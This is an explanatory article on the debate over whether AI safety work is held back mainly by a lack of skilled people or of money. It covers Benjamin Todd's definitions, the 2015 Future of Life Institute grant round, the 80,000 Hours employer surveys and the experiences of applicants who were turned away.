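# Talent-constrained versus funding-constrained: the debate over what limits AI safety work

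## What it means for a field to be short of talent or short of funding

AI safety is technical research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its researchers work in universities, non-profits, government bodies and the companies that build the systems. Philanthropists, companies and governments fund it. Since about 2015, people in and around the field have argued over whether it mainly lacks money or mainly lacks people able to do the research. A donor needs an answer to judge whether another grant will produce anything, and a graduate needs one to choose between training as a researcher and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

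Philanthropy gets disproportionate attention in the debate, partly because of doubts about what companies will pay for. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, argues that a company at the frontier gets the rewards of faster progress immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by others, so competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety. Coefficient Giving is making a case for funders like itself, but the reasoning is ordinary economics. It also means that the field has no single pool of money, so a company's generous research budget does not help a non-profit that cannot make payroll.

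Many of the early donors came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit in that movement, gives career advice. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began making AI safety grants in 2015. Most of the money it gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund backed individuals and small new projects. EA Funds, which ran it, reports more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and the fund's closure in 2026, an average of a little over $40,000 each. EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million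 in 2026, some of it for climate and animal welfare.

### The definitions

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in the organization's essay *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that people had become scarcer than money in most causes that effective altruists supported. He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. A field is funding-constrained when capable people and sound projects are available but lack of money stops them.

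*Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, describes two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million a year, barely covers its costs, and has several good applicants it cannot afford to hire. A is more talent-constrained and B is more funding-constrained, with a spectrum between them.

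The marginal product of an input is the output that one more unit of it adds while everything else stays the same. Todd's definition compares the marginal product of a person with that of a salary's worth of money. He restated it for economists in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which output grows when an input grows by one per cent. In this version, a cause is talent-constrained when output responds much more strongly to the talent than to the funding that would hire it at market rates.

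80,000 Hours also used another test, which it set out in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), an article correcting readers' misunderstandings of the term. By this test, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This compares the value of the person's work with their possible donations rather than their salary, which can change the verdict. Suppose a researcher costs $80,000 a year, does work worth $200,000 to the employer, and could instead donate $250,000 a year from a job in finance. The employer would be short of talent under the 2015 definition but not under the 2018 one, because the researcher would contribute more by donating.

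Under any of these definitions, a field can be talent-constrained even if good people are not generally hard to find. Todd's example was academic science, where many trained researchers cannot get posts for lack of funding. He still classed science as more talent-constrained than funding-constrained, because the best researchers can usually get posts and produce far more than the median researcher. So a field can turn away many competent applicants and still be talent-constrained in his sense.

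### A worked example

The following field is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Its yearly output is

Y = 2ML / (M + L)

where M is money, counted in units of one salary, and L is the number of skilled people. The formula ignores the question of who pays the newcomers' wages. It starts with 100 units of money and 50 people.

| Change | M | L | Output Y | Value of one more person, in salaries |
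|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 4 |
| Money doubles | 200 | 50 | 80 | 16 |
| People double | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Both double | 200 | 100 | 133.3 | 4 |

At the starting point, one more person adds about 0.88 to output and one more salary's worth of money adds about 0.22, so the last column shows a ratio of 4. In general, with M units of money and L people, the marginal product of a person is 2M²/(M + L)² and that of a unit of money is 2L²/(M + L)². The ratio of the first to the second is (M/L)². The field starts with twice as many units of money as people, which gives 2², or 4. Doubling the money alone raises the ratio to 4², or 16.

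A rich donor has entered the field, so each further unit of money now adds only 0.08. By Todd's definition, this has made the field far more talent-constrained, although no researcher has left and nobody's skills have changed.

How sharply this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If money could replace people perfectly, any shortage would be a shortage of money. If the inputs worked only in fixed proportions, as with pilots and single-seat aircraft, a surplus of one would add nothing to output. Todd's position lies between these extremes, as does the formula. He wrote that labour and capital are imperfect substitutes and that labour itself comes in many types. In the formula the elasticity of substitution is one half, so a one per cent rise in the ratio of money to people makes a person about two per cent more valuable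 relative to money. With 50 people, output cannot exceed 100 however much money is added, and the field can reach that same level by doubling its people on its original budget.

Todd's two versions of the definition give different numbers here. At the starting point, the elasticity of output is two thirds for people and one third for money, a ratio of 2, while the ratio of marginal products is 4. With some other formulas, the two versions can disagree about which input is scarcer. An employer who says that a hire is worth several times the salary is making a claim about marginal products, which is weaker evidence than it seems of how the whole field would respond to a larger budget.

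### Short of both, or of neither

A ratio also doesn't show absolute levels. In the illustrative field, more money and more people each help, but output doubles only if both double. Todd accepted that many causes are short of both inputs. The 2018 article by 80,000 Hours describes an organisation with a simple programme that it could expand without much management, but only by hiring expensive staff with a rare skill that is hard to test for. It would need both money and people to expand.

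Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in a 2018 survey that neither funding nor skills held them back. An organisation can instead lack managers, a way to coordinate its staff, or a convincing idea of what to do next. The formula can include such a limit as an extra condition. If the field's managers can oversee only 60 units of work, output stops at 60 instead of 66.7, and more money or another researcher doesn't raise it. Peter Wildeford (2024), discussing his *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*, guessed that most people would name funding, talent or management as their constraint. One reader suspected that many should name something else, because it is easy to think of research questions that seem good, but very little research turns out to matter much.

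Limits of this kind determine a field's absorptive capacity, which is the rate at which it can take in extra money or people without a large fall in what each adds. Money reaches research through organisations that can hire and run projects. EA Funds argues that AI safety has built plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants for individuals, but far less that helps people start the organisations to employ them. EA Funds is raising money for that purpose, so it has an interest in the diagnosis. The distinction between training people and creating places for them is still useful, because a field can do the first faster than the second, and to the people left without places this looks like a shortage of funding.

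Funders judge proposals against a funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which they reject them. Coefficient Giving refers to its "cost-effectiveness bar", though for causes such as catastrophic risk, where the final goal is too hard to measure, it relies more on ranking and qualitative comparison than on calculation. When a proposal is rejected, the applicant, who has a team and a plan and lacks only money, can call the field funding-constrained, while the funder, who has money but has not seen a good enough proposal, can call it talent-constrained. Who is right depends on whether the bar is set correctly given what else the money could do, now or in later years, so counting rejected proposals does not settle the question.

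### Why not pay more?

More than a year before Todd's essay, Vipul Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, raised an objection that still comes up. He called an organisation talent-constrained if it would rather have one superstar than enough extra money to hire several people at its current salaries. He asked why such an organisation does not offer the superstar that money. An organisation that cannot find staff at its current salaries may simply be paying too little.

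Naik considered five possible explanations. The first is that the employer has no cash to offer, in which case cash is the problem and the label is wrong. The second is that no suitable person exists, in which case the employer is wishing for something impossible, though Naik allowed that society might need to train more people. The third is that the right people should accept low pay, because holding out for more suggests weak commitment. The fourth is that unequal pay damages morale, and the fifth is that employers and funders irrationally dislike high salaries.

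Some of the most informative replies came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that was trying to hire mathematicians for AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, ranked morale first, dislike of high salaries second and real scarcity third. Luke Muehlhauser, then its chief executive, gave the same ranking. He conceded much of Naik's point by admitting that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries and that his board had twice been right to be less timid.

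Muehlhauser conceded only part of this. He wrote that the world does not train people for this research as it trains programmers, and that he knew of no star mathematician who wanted to do the research but would only do it for a high salary. If he had known of one who seemed a good hire, he would have asked donors for the money. Another commenter asked whether $10 million a year would persuade Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, to join. Muehlhauser answered that a researcher with no real interest in the problem would drift towards work that suited his own career. But Yudkowsky had already pointed out that an employer that never advertises a superstar's salary may never hear from the people who would come for one. MIRI's failure to meet such people is therefore weak evidence that they did not exist.

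Todd argued that higher salaries would not help AI safety much, because the skills take many years to gain and few people are interested in the research. He also argued that outsiders find it hard to tell from day to day whether the research is making progress, so a funder who hires computer scientists indifferent to the risks can neither specify the work well nor check it. He concluded that in practice only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring. This seems too strong as a general rule, since companies employ researchers who do not share the founders' beliefs. It is more plausible for a young field that has not agreed on what good work looks like.

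The objection is weaker still because the field needs different kinds of workers. In 2018, 80,000 Hours said AI work lacked machine-learning researchers who understood safety, operations staff able to run a small non-profit, strategy researchers who could clarify confused questions, and policy experts with a route into government. Offering a large salary to one of these groups does not produce more people in another.

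Attracting a new hire with higher pay can also mean raising the pay of existing staff. The same article gives the example of an employer with ten people on equal pay who must raise all salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more. The payroll rises from 10 old salaries to 12.1, so the eleventh person costs 2.1 old salaries. In the illustrative field above, where a person is worth four, the hire is worth more than it costs, and Naik is right that the employer should pay more. If the employer had to double everyone's pay, the payroll would rise from 10 to 22 old salaries. The eleventh person would then cost 12, and refusing to raise pay would be sensible even though the field was badly short of people. The disagreement therefore depends on how many more suitable people apply when pay rises, which neither Naik nor those who answered him measured.

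In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, Jon Behar (2019) in effect built the objection into the definition. He would reserve "talent-constrained" for organisations that cannot get the people they need despite paying competitively. This is stricter than Todd's definition and excludes an employer that reports a shortage while paying half the market rate.

### The time allowed

In his original account, Todd wrote that money and talent can always be exchanged at some rate, but that in a talent-constrained cause the exchange is hard and slow, because a funder must pay unusually high salaries or wait for new people to train. The number of skilled researchers is close to fixed over a few months, but over ten years it depends partly on what funders spent on courses, doctorates and supervised first jobs.

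Suppose the illustrative field's money has doubled to 200 units, and it spends 50 units a year on training, which from the fourth year keeps 25 more skilled people at work. For the first three years it has 150 units for research and 50 people, and produces 75 a year, compared with the 80 it would produce by spending everything on research. From the fourth year it has 75 people and produces 100, which makes up the total loss of 15 within a year. A funder who cares only about the next three years should not pay for the training, and will find that the field remains short of talent. A funder with a ten-year horizon, looking at the same people and money, can treat much of that shortage as something that spending on training can fix.

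Employers and the people they hope to hire also plan over different horizons. 80,000 Hours observed that organisations usually describe their needs for the next year or so, while someone deciding what to study is betting on the next five to twenty. A donor who learns that money has become the scarcer input can respond within weeks, but a student three years into a doctorate cannot change course that quickly, and the shortage that prompted the training may have gone by the time it ends.

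## 2013 to 2015: how people came to be seen as scarcer than money

Effective altruism began with people asking where to donate. Its most successful organisation, GiveWell, evaluates charities, and its most distinctive career advice was earning to give. The careers section of the *EA Handbook*, an early collection of introductory essays, opens with the philosopher William MacAskill telling readers to "Go Work on Wall Street".

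Jeff Kaufman, who was earning to give himself, estimated in *Money vs Talent* (2013) how many donors the movement needed for each person researching charities. GiveWell had eight full-time employees and had found charities that could use about $25 million more a year, or roughly $3 million per employee. He raised this to $5 million because GiveWell had done most of the work with fewer staff. He could give about $50,000 a year, so he concluded that very roughly 100 people should earn to give for every researcher.

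The estimate leaves out very rich donors. At the end of 2012, Good Ventures gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities, according to 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013). That is as much as 40 people like Kaufman would give in a year, and Good Ventures was backed by billions of dollars. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013) noted that a year later Good Ventures was still saving the overwhelming majority of its money until someone found better uses for it.

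Karnofsky thought GiveWell needed people more than money. In a conference call on career choice, which Todd later quoted for 80,000 Hours, he described GiveWell as "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". He said it lacked people who knew their subjects and how to get things done, and he doubted that more money would buy a proportionate increase in all of this knowledge. Todd dated the remark to 2013, but *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (Karnofsky, 2014) dates the call to 23 January 2014.

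Karnofsky hedged the remark by saying that the situation might be temporary and that more money would still help. He was also talking about GiveWell and effective altruism in general, not AI safety. An organisation that looks for uses for money will feel short of knowledge whenever a very large donor arrives, even if the charities it studies lack money.

### The 2015 grant round

AI safety had its first formal call for research proposals in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk took part and afterwards gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Most of it was for technical work, according to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised (CSER, 2015).

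FLI offered about $6 million of this in a first round. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited academics and other non-profit researchers to apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 per project, or more for a policy centre, over up to three years. Applicants did not need to have published on the subject, because FLI wanted to attract people from other fields. The call opened on 22 January and closed on 1 March, according to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015).

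About 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total. Tegmark (2015) called the response overwhelming in *AI grant results* and reported that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July, FLI announced the 37 projects that would share about $7 million. Kumar (2015) recorded in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI kept Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. About one applicant in eight got a grant, and the grants came to about 7 per cent of the money requested.

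The part above $6 million came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $1,186,000. Its programme officer Howie Lempel had read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the review panel's meeting in late June, it set the exact figure at the amount needed to fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest.

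This grant is the best evidence from 2015 for the view that good proposals had run out. A foundation backed by billions of dollars joined the round to fund good work, and stopped at $1.2 million. Its staff had also found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's poll of reviewers had led them to expect. They noted that FLI, which was raising money from them, had a reason to present the proposals favourably.

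The number of good proposals may also have depended on the round's terms. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped overheads, the share a university takes for its own costs, at 15 per cent. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the stages, and deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy believed that long applications, modest sums and pressure on budgets had made applying less worthwhile, but this was a guess, because it never asked the applicants why they had withdrawn. A round with bigger grants and more notice might have drawn more strong proposals from the same researchers.

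The 300 applications also don't prove that the field was full of fundable work, because applying took little effort. A first-stage project application needed a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of up to 200 words and a CV.

Even Musk's money was hard to spend in full. He had capped this round at $6 million and required FLI to pay out $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project used none of the money for the second and third years, and few proposals could fill that gap. Lempel helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit this schedule. FLI was short of money it could spend on the projects at hand, although it had $4 million in reserve.

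Open Philanthropy's supposedly complete set of strong proposals also depended on who read them. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff recalled that Amodei had argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. The staff believed that these four would probably have been rejected at the first stage without him.

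According to the same review, about eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the line for funding until Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is better than one would expect if quality dropped sharply just below the line. But eight projects judged on first-year reports are weak evidence, and nobody knows how the other 260 or so would have done.

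The staff had also grown more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as safety research. When a new source of money appears, some of the additional proposals will be for relabeled work, and a funder needs expert readers to spot them. Lempel thought taking part in the round had been worth the $1.2 million, but was less sure it had been worth his own time.

### Todd's case and his forecasts

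80,000 Hours published Todd's essay on 27 November 2015, almost five months after FLI announced its winners. In part of it, he attacked calculations like Kaufman's. An article on the Effective Altruism Forum had argued that in the long run 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give, because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of people to run and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell recommends this charity precisely because it lacks money. He argued that someone who based the calculation on GiveWell, or on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre, would conclude that nearly everyone should do the work directly.

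This is a good objection to the 50 to 80 per cent figure, but Todd's own examples are just as selective. The important question is how much money and work each of the movement's causes could use, and he went through them one at a time. He thought campaigning against factory farming was mainly short of money, since its charities had keen volunteers they could not afford to hire. Cash transfers to very poor people could also absorb far more money.

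He put AI safety among the causes that were mainly short of people. FHI and CSER had recently won large academic grants, and he wrote that they might not be able to fill all the posts. He cited Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's addition, which he rounded to $1 million and said was the amount the remaining high-quality proposals needed. He also knew of other major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

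None of this evidence is very strong. Todd was only predicting that posts would go unfilled, and readers could not check what unnamed billionaires had told him. He was right about the purpose of Open Philanthropy's grant, but he left out that it was needed because there were more good proposals than the available money could fund. He had recommended testing for a shortage by asking a cause's leaders how much funding they would trade for a new hire. He reported no such answers for AI safety, but he did for biomedical research. Four professors there estimated the value of an especially good researcher. The lowest estimate was around £100,000 a year, and two were in the millions.

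He forecast that people would become even scarcer relative to money within two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, because many of them had high earning potential but had only just started their careers.

Open Philanthropy was the larger source of funding. It was giving away several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give as much as $8 billion. Ten days before Todd's essay, Karnofsky (2015) explained in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?* that grants had been small because his staff had preferred to build capacity first. On GiveWell's blog, where the post also appeared, he said this meant choosing focus areas and hiring programme staff, and that the long-term aim was to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

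Todd roughly estimated how fast Open Philanthropy would have to give the money away. At a return of 5 per cent, $8 billion earns $400 million a year, so the fund would never shrink if it gave away less than that. Spreading the $8 billion itself over 40 years adds $200 million a year, for a total of $600 million. But returns fall as the fund shrinks, so paying out $600 million every year would exhaust it well before 40 years. About $466 million a year would make it last that long. Todd's main conclusion, that Open Philanthropy would have to give well over $400 million a year to spend everything, holds if "well over" is read loosely. It implied roughly a tenfold increase in giving.

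He could find nothing comparable that would increase the number of people doing the work. The most plausible source of growth was existing staff gaining experience and learning to use larger sums, but he doubted that this would amount to a tenfold increase in a few years. The money might attract newcomers, but someone would have to train them, come to trust them and build organisations to employ them. In the previous section's example field, ten times the money with the same 50 people would make one more person a hundred times as valuable, relative to money, as before.

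But the forecast was about effective altruism as a whole. Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority only in March 2015, and its $8 billion was for whatever causes it judged best. A tenfold rise in its giving could have left AI safety with almost no extra money. Funding did grow, and by 2021 the movement had billions unspent.

### Why he expected the imbalance to last

Todd called his longer-term arguments speculative. One was that effective altruists had a good record of attracting rich outsiders, such as Good Ventures and the investor Peter Thiel. The movement was still tiny compared with American philanthropy, science funding or foreign aid, each worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In his experience, raising such money was easier than hiring many people who did not share the movement's outlook. He also argued that the movement appealed to people with quantitative skills in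 finance and technology, so its new members would tend to be large donors.

This last argument is weaker for AI safety than for most causes, because a programmer or mathematician who can earn a lot may also be able to do the research. The advice such people get partly determines whether they become donors or researchers, and Todd was advising them to donate less and do more direct work. If enough of them followed his advice, it would make his own forecast wrong.

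He also argued that money is easy to move. Once someone finds a funding gap, any donor can fill it, and the largest funders can take the best opportunities first, but building a team whose members trust each other takes years. In a footnote he described as especially uncertain, he generalised the difficulty of supervising researchers who do not share a funder's aims. Once a funder has hired everyone it trusts, it must either give up on work that is hard to monitor or pay much more to align people's incentives with its own. On this view, nearly every ambitious cause ends up short of people. The exceptions are simple programmes, such as handing out malaria nets, whose results a donor can easily check.

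Todd conceded several points to the other side:

- A gap in funding is open to anyone with money, while a gap in talent suits only people with a particular skill. Research on where to donate is therefore useful to more people, and it is easier to build a movement around.
- Donors can add money to a standard programme and measure what happens, ideally in a randomised trial. It is much harder to measure what an additional researcher achieves.
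- Someone who wants to devote 30 per cent of their resources to a cause can give away 30 per cent of their income. Few jobs can be done with 30 per cent of one's working time.

He agreed that these were reasons for the movement to start with donations, but thought it was time to change. He still recommended earning to give for some people, including those unusually suited to a very well-paid job and those too unsure about causes to commit a career to one.

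### Three claims about AI safety

In his paragraph on AI safety, Todd said that few people had the skills needed, that money could not produce such people quickly, and that some funders doubted whether the research could make progress at all. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

If few people have the skills, the remedy is to train more of them or to recruit from neighbouring fields. The number of people with the skills depends on who is included. FLI's winners included Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, a past and a serving president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich said that his project broke with traditional research in the field. A count of AI safety specialists in 2014 would probably have missed both. Recruiting an established professor takes far less time than training a new one, so a funder should find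 out which kind of shortage it faces before paying for doctorates.

If money works slowly, funders need to start early and commit for long enough to let people change direction. FLI's experience counts partly against Todd here, since it found 37 teams within six months of Musk's donation. But the projects were small, and Open Philanthropy noticed that many had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Because FLI paid in consecutive one-year grants, some grantees found it harder to plan hires and get their universities to approve them. Three years of guaranteed money would have helped these teams more than a larger number of applicants. Neither higher pay nor more patience will help if researchers take the money and carry on with their old work. In that case, the funder needs better judges of research.

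Todd wrote that when funders doubted the research could succeed, the priority was for someone to demonstrate progress, and that earlier demonstrations had brought large increases in funding. A demonstration takes a few researchers with a good idea and enough money to try it. Training a hundred more people would not reassure a funder who thinks the problem is hopeless, and if the funder is right, the trainees' work would be wasted.

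This claim also doesn't really describe a talent shortage. If funders reject a capable researcher's proposal because they doubt the whole subject, the researcher is short of money, even if a result could one day change the funders' minds. Other funders may decide not to wait for the doubt to be resolved. Open Philanthropy said the most significant risk of its 2015 grant was that the research would contribute nothing useful, and called that risk intrinsic to the field, but funded the projects anyway.

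## 2016 to 2019: surveys of employers, and the applicants they turned away

Todd proposed testing for a talent shortage by asking a cause's leaders how much money they would trade for a new hire. 80,000 Hours began surveying employers in August 2016, asking 16 effective altruism organisations about their hiring needs. It published the results in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), then ran two longer surveys, which produced the dollar figures that people argued about for the next few years.

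### The questions and the answers

80,000 Hours gathered most of the answers at meetings of effective altruism leaders in Oakland, California. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 37, though many skipped some questions. 80,000 Hours tried to include someone from every organisation with full-time staff whose founders identified strongly with effective altruism.

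Most of these people did not work in AI safety. In 2018, seven of the 37 worked at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the research group AI Impacts or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The others included charity evaluators, career advisers, animal welfare researchers and four people from Open Philanthropy.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents to imagine losing a typical recent hire for three years, and to say how much money they would need that day to be "indifferent about that person having to stop working for you or anyone". They answered once for a senior hire, typically a chief executive or a director of research or operations, and once for a junior hire, such as a research assistant, an events organiser or a web developer.

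| Value of a recent hire over three years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 (24 answers) | $500,000 | $1 million | $19 million | $8.2 million |
| Senior, 2018 (27 answers) | $380,000 | $3 million | $20 million | $7.4 million |
| Junior, 2017 (23 answers) | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| Junior, 2018 (26 answers) | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million | $1.05 million |

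In 2018, the 90th percentile answer was more than fifty times the 10th for both kinds of hire. The means are close to useless. In its original 2017 write-up, 80,000 Hours gave a mean of $7.6 million for senior hires, which fell to $3.6 million without one outlier, so the outlier must have been roughly $100 million.

80,000 Hours described the 2017 and 2018 answers as very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. The wording had also changed. Respondents in 2017 imagined being unable to hire the person for another three years, while those in 2018 imagined losing someone they had already trained, which is a bigger loss. With about 25 answers a year, the surveys cannot show how much of the rise came from the new wording, a different mix of respondents or a real change.

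80,000 Hours also asked how much talent and funding each held the organisation back, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.6 for talent and 1.1 for funding in 2017, then 2.8 and 1.5 in 2018. The median funding score rose from 1 to 2, so if anything money had become slightly scarcer. The organisers of the 2019 leaders' meeting used a scale from 1 to 5, where a 1 for funding meant that cost was never a practical limit and a 5 for talent meant that the organisation could not get any of the people it needed. Organisations typically put themselves at 1 for funding and 3 for talent. In a discussion of *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*, one of the organisers acknowledged that the attendees leaned towards work on the long-term future. They were therefore a poor sample of effective altruists, though their answers are more relevant to AI safety.

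A less well-known question from 2017 was closer to Todd's elasticity-based definition. 80,000 Hours asked how much more good an organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The median answers from 18 people were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. Talent still ranked ahead of funding, but by much less than valuing a hire at a million dollars suggests. At the same meeting, 20 people compared a donor who had to give away $1 billion with one who had to give away $100 million. Their median guess was that the richer donor would do 4.5 times as much good, so they thought there were still good uses for large sums.

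80,000 Hours asked about AI jobs separately in 2018. Eighteen people estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay for the movement to gain one person who could get a particular kind of job.

| Job the new person could get | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $8.2 million |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $10 million |
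| AI-related job as a senior security official in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $21.5 million |

These values cover all the work the person would ever do, yet the median for a technical safety researcher is lower than the median for three years of a senior hire. The two medians could both make sense if respondents valued work in the near future far more than later work. In another question, the median respondent thought one good hire now was worth two arriving in two years, which implies a discount rate of 41 per cent a year. At that rate, the first three years account for almost two thirds of the value of a career that never ended. But 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the discount rates, and some respondents had misunderstood the question.

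Respondents also had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have considered that year's grants for work on the long-term future, while others may have considered the last dollar it would spend, perhaps on global health decades later. Most of the estimates came from outsiders, since at least 11 of the 18 respondents worked somewhere other than the six AI and AI safety groups named above.

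### What the value of a hire measures

Employers answered the main question with an amount of extra donations to their own organisation, so a high answer could mean that the employee was very productive or that the employer had little use for more money.

80,000 Hours put the same question to staff at animal welfare and global poverty charities. Six answered, with medians of $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the medians in the main survey. Nine rated their constraints on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings, less one point to match the main survey's scale, averaged 2.6 for talent and 1.6 for funding, compared with 2.8 and 1.5 among the leaders. The two groups rated their shortages almost identically but valued hires very differently. Unless hires at poverty and animal charities are a tenth as useful, much of the difference must come from what an extra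 dollar was worth to each employer. With so few answers, this is only suggestive.

80,000 Hours later gave the same explanation in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019). An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants to expand is nearly indifferent to another donation, so it would ask for an enormous sum to give up a recent hire. Respondents should have considered passing the money to a needier charity, but the question did not prompt them to. If they ignored that option, their answers are a poor guide to how much a donor should pay for research.

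There is some basis for these figures, however. 80,000 Hours pointed out that GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who made its recommendations a few per cent better could be worth millions of dollars over three years. This calculation works for GiveWell because its researchers influence how a large amount of other people's money is spent and can estimate the results. The same calculation is much harder for a researcher at MIRI.

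The answers should also be net of salary, since an employer that loses someone stops paying them. Suppose a junior employee costs $100,000 a year. If the employer would want $450,000 to make up for losing them for three years, it values those years of work at $750,000, or two and a half times what it pays. That would meet Todd's 2015 definition of a talent shortage.

The 2018 definition compares taking a job with earning to give, so the spread of employers' answers matters more than the median. The median employer valued a junior hire at $150,000 a year in donations, while the employer at the 10th percentile gave a value of only $20,000. Jeff Kaufman, who could give about $50,000 a year, would have done more good by working for the median employer than by donating to it, but the reverse was true for the employer at the 10th percentile.

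Respondents probably spent only a couple of minutes on their answers, and 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had likely inflated the figures. People can more easily imagine the damage when a colleague leaves than how everyone would adapt. Employers may also overrate people they chose themselves. Other biases would lower the figures. Respondents might avoid a very high answer in case it put donors off, and a quick estimate can miss the chance that a junior employee will become a manager. Respondents in 2018 may also have remembered the previous year's results.

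### Why the employers did not hire faster

Readers noticed that employers who valued their staff so highly were growing slowly and rejecting people who looked qualified. In response, 80,000 Hours published *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), which estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people in the past year, more than critics assumed. Its main explanation was that the survey had covered existing staff, whom employers had already found, trained and learned to trust. Employers would have to do all of this again for a new hire, who might not work out.

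The organisations surveyed had fewer than 30 staff each. If an organisation of that size limits how fast it grows, it has only a few places to fill each year. It will turn away many good candidates, even though it values a better one very highly.

80,000 Hours used invented numbers to illustrate the cost of management. In its example, each new employee takes up a tenth of a manager's time, and that tenth is worth $100,000 a year. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000, so after subtracting the manager's time they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The strongest candidate's work is worth 36 per cent more than the second's, but hiring that candidate adds five times as much. An employer in this position would hate to lose its best recruit and would have no reason to hire the weakest candidate.

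The best candidate is also hard to identify in advance. In 2018, Open Philanthropy recruited research analysts with a long series of tests. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved there from MIRI, reported that in most cases his team could not judge who would fit the role until about two months into a trial in the office.

All this explains the slow hiring, but it weakens the case for applying. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' post, a reader called Alex, who had recruited for an organisation outside the movement, argued that every extra burden of hiring was another reason to earn to give, because a donor does not use up managers' time. 80,000 Hours replied that donations usually pay for new staff, so donating creates the same burden. Alex disagreed, saying that if these organisations were limited by how fast they could grow, they would spend extra money on higher salaries, advertising or grants to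 others.

Todd then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. A new hire who adds $1 million raises its impact by 10 per cent, but its managers may have better uses for their time than hiring. Alex replied that the value of the managers' alternative work must then be subtracted from the $1 million. He argued that if they already divide their time sensibly between hiring and other work, the net value of one more hire is roughly zero. Todd broadly agreed but doubted that hiring costs were the main reason for the high figures.

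Alex had the stronger argument, at least about how the figures could be used. They are most relevant to an employee who is thinking of leaving. An applicant needs to know the value of a future hire after subtracting all the costs still to come, and 80,000 Hours had not asked about that. The staff member who wrote the question conceded that the framing was probably a mistake. He had chosen it because employers can judge a colleague they know more reliably than one they have yet to find.

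### The applicants

In early 2019, an applicant writing under a pseudonym published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), which describes applying for 20 positions in 12 months without receiving an offer. The applicant abandoned three of the applications, and one employer decided to hire nobody. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applications took about 300 hours, including 50 on one for a research scholars programme at FHI, and employers paid for some of that time in four cases. The applicant also knew several other people with similar records who had made at least five applications and failed every time.

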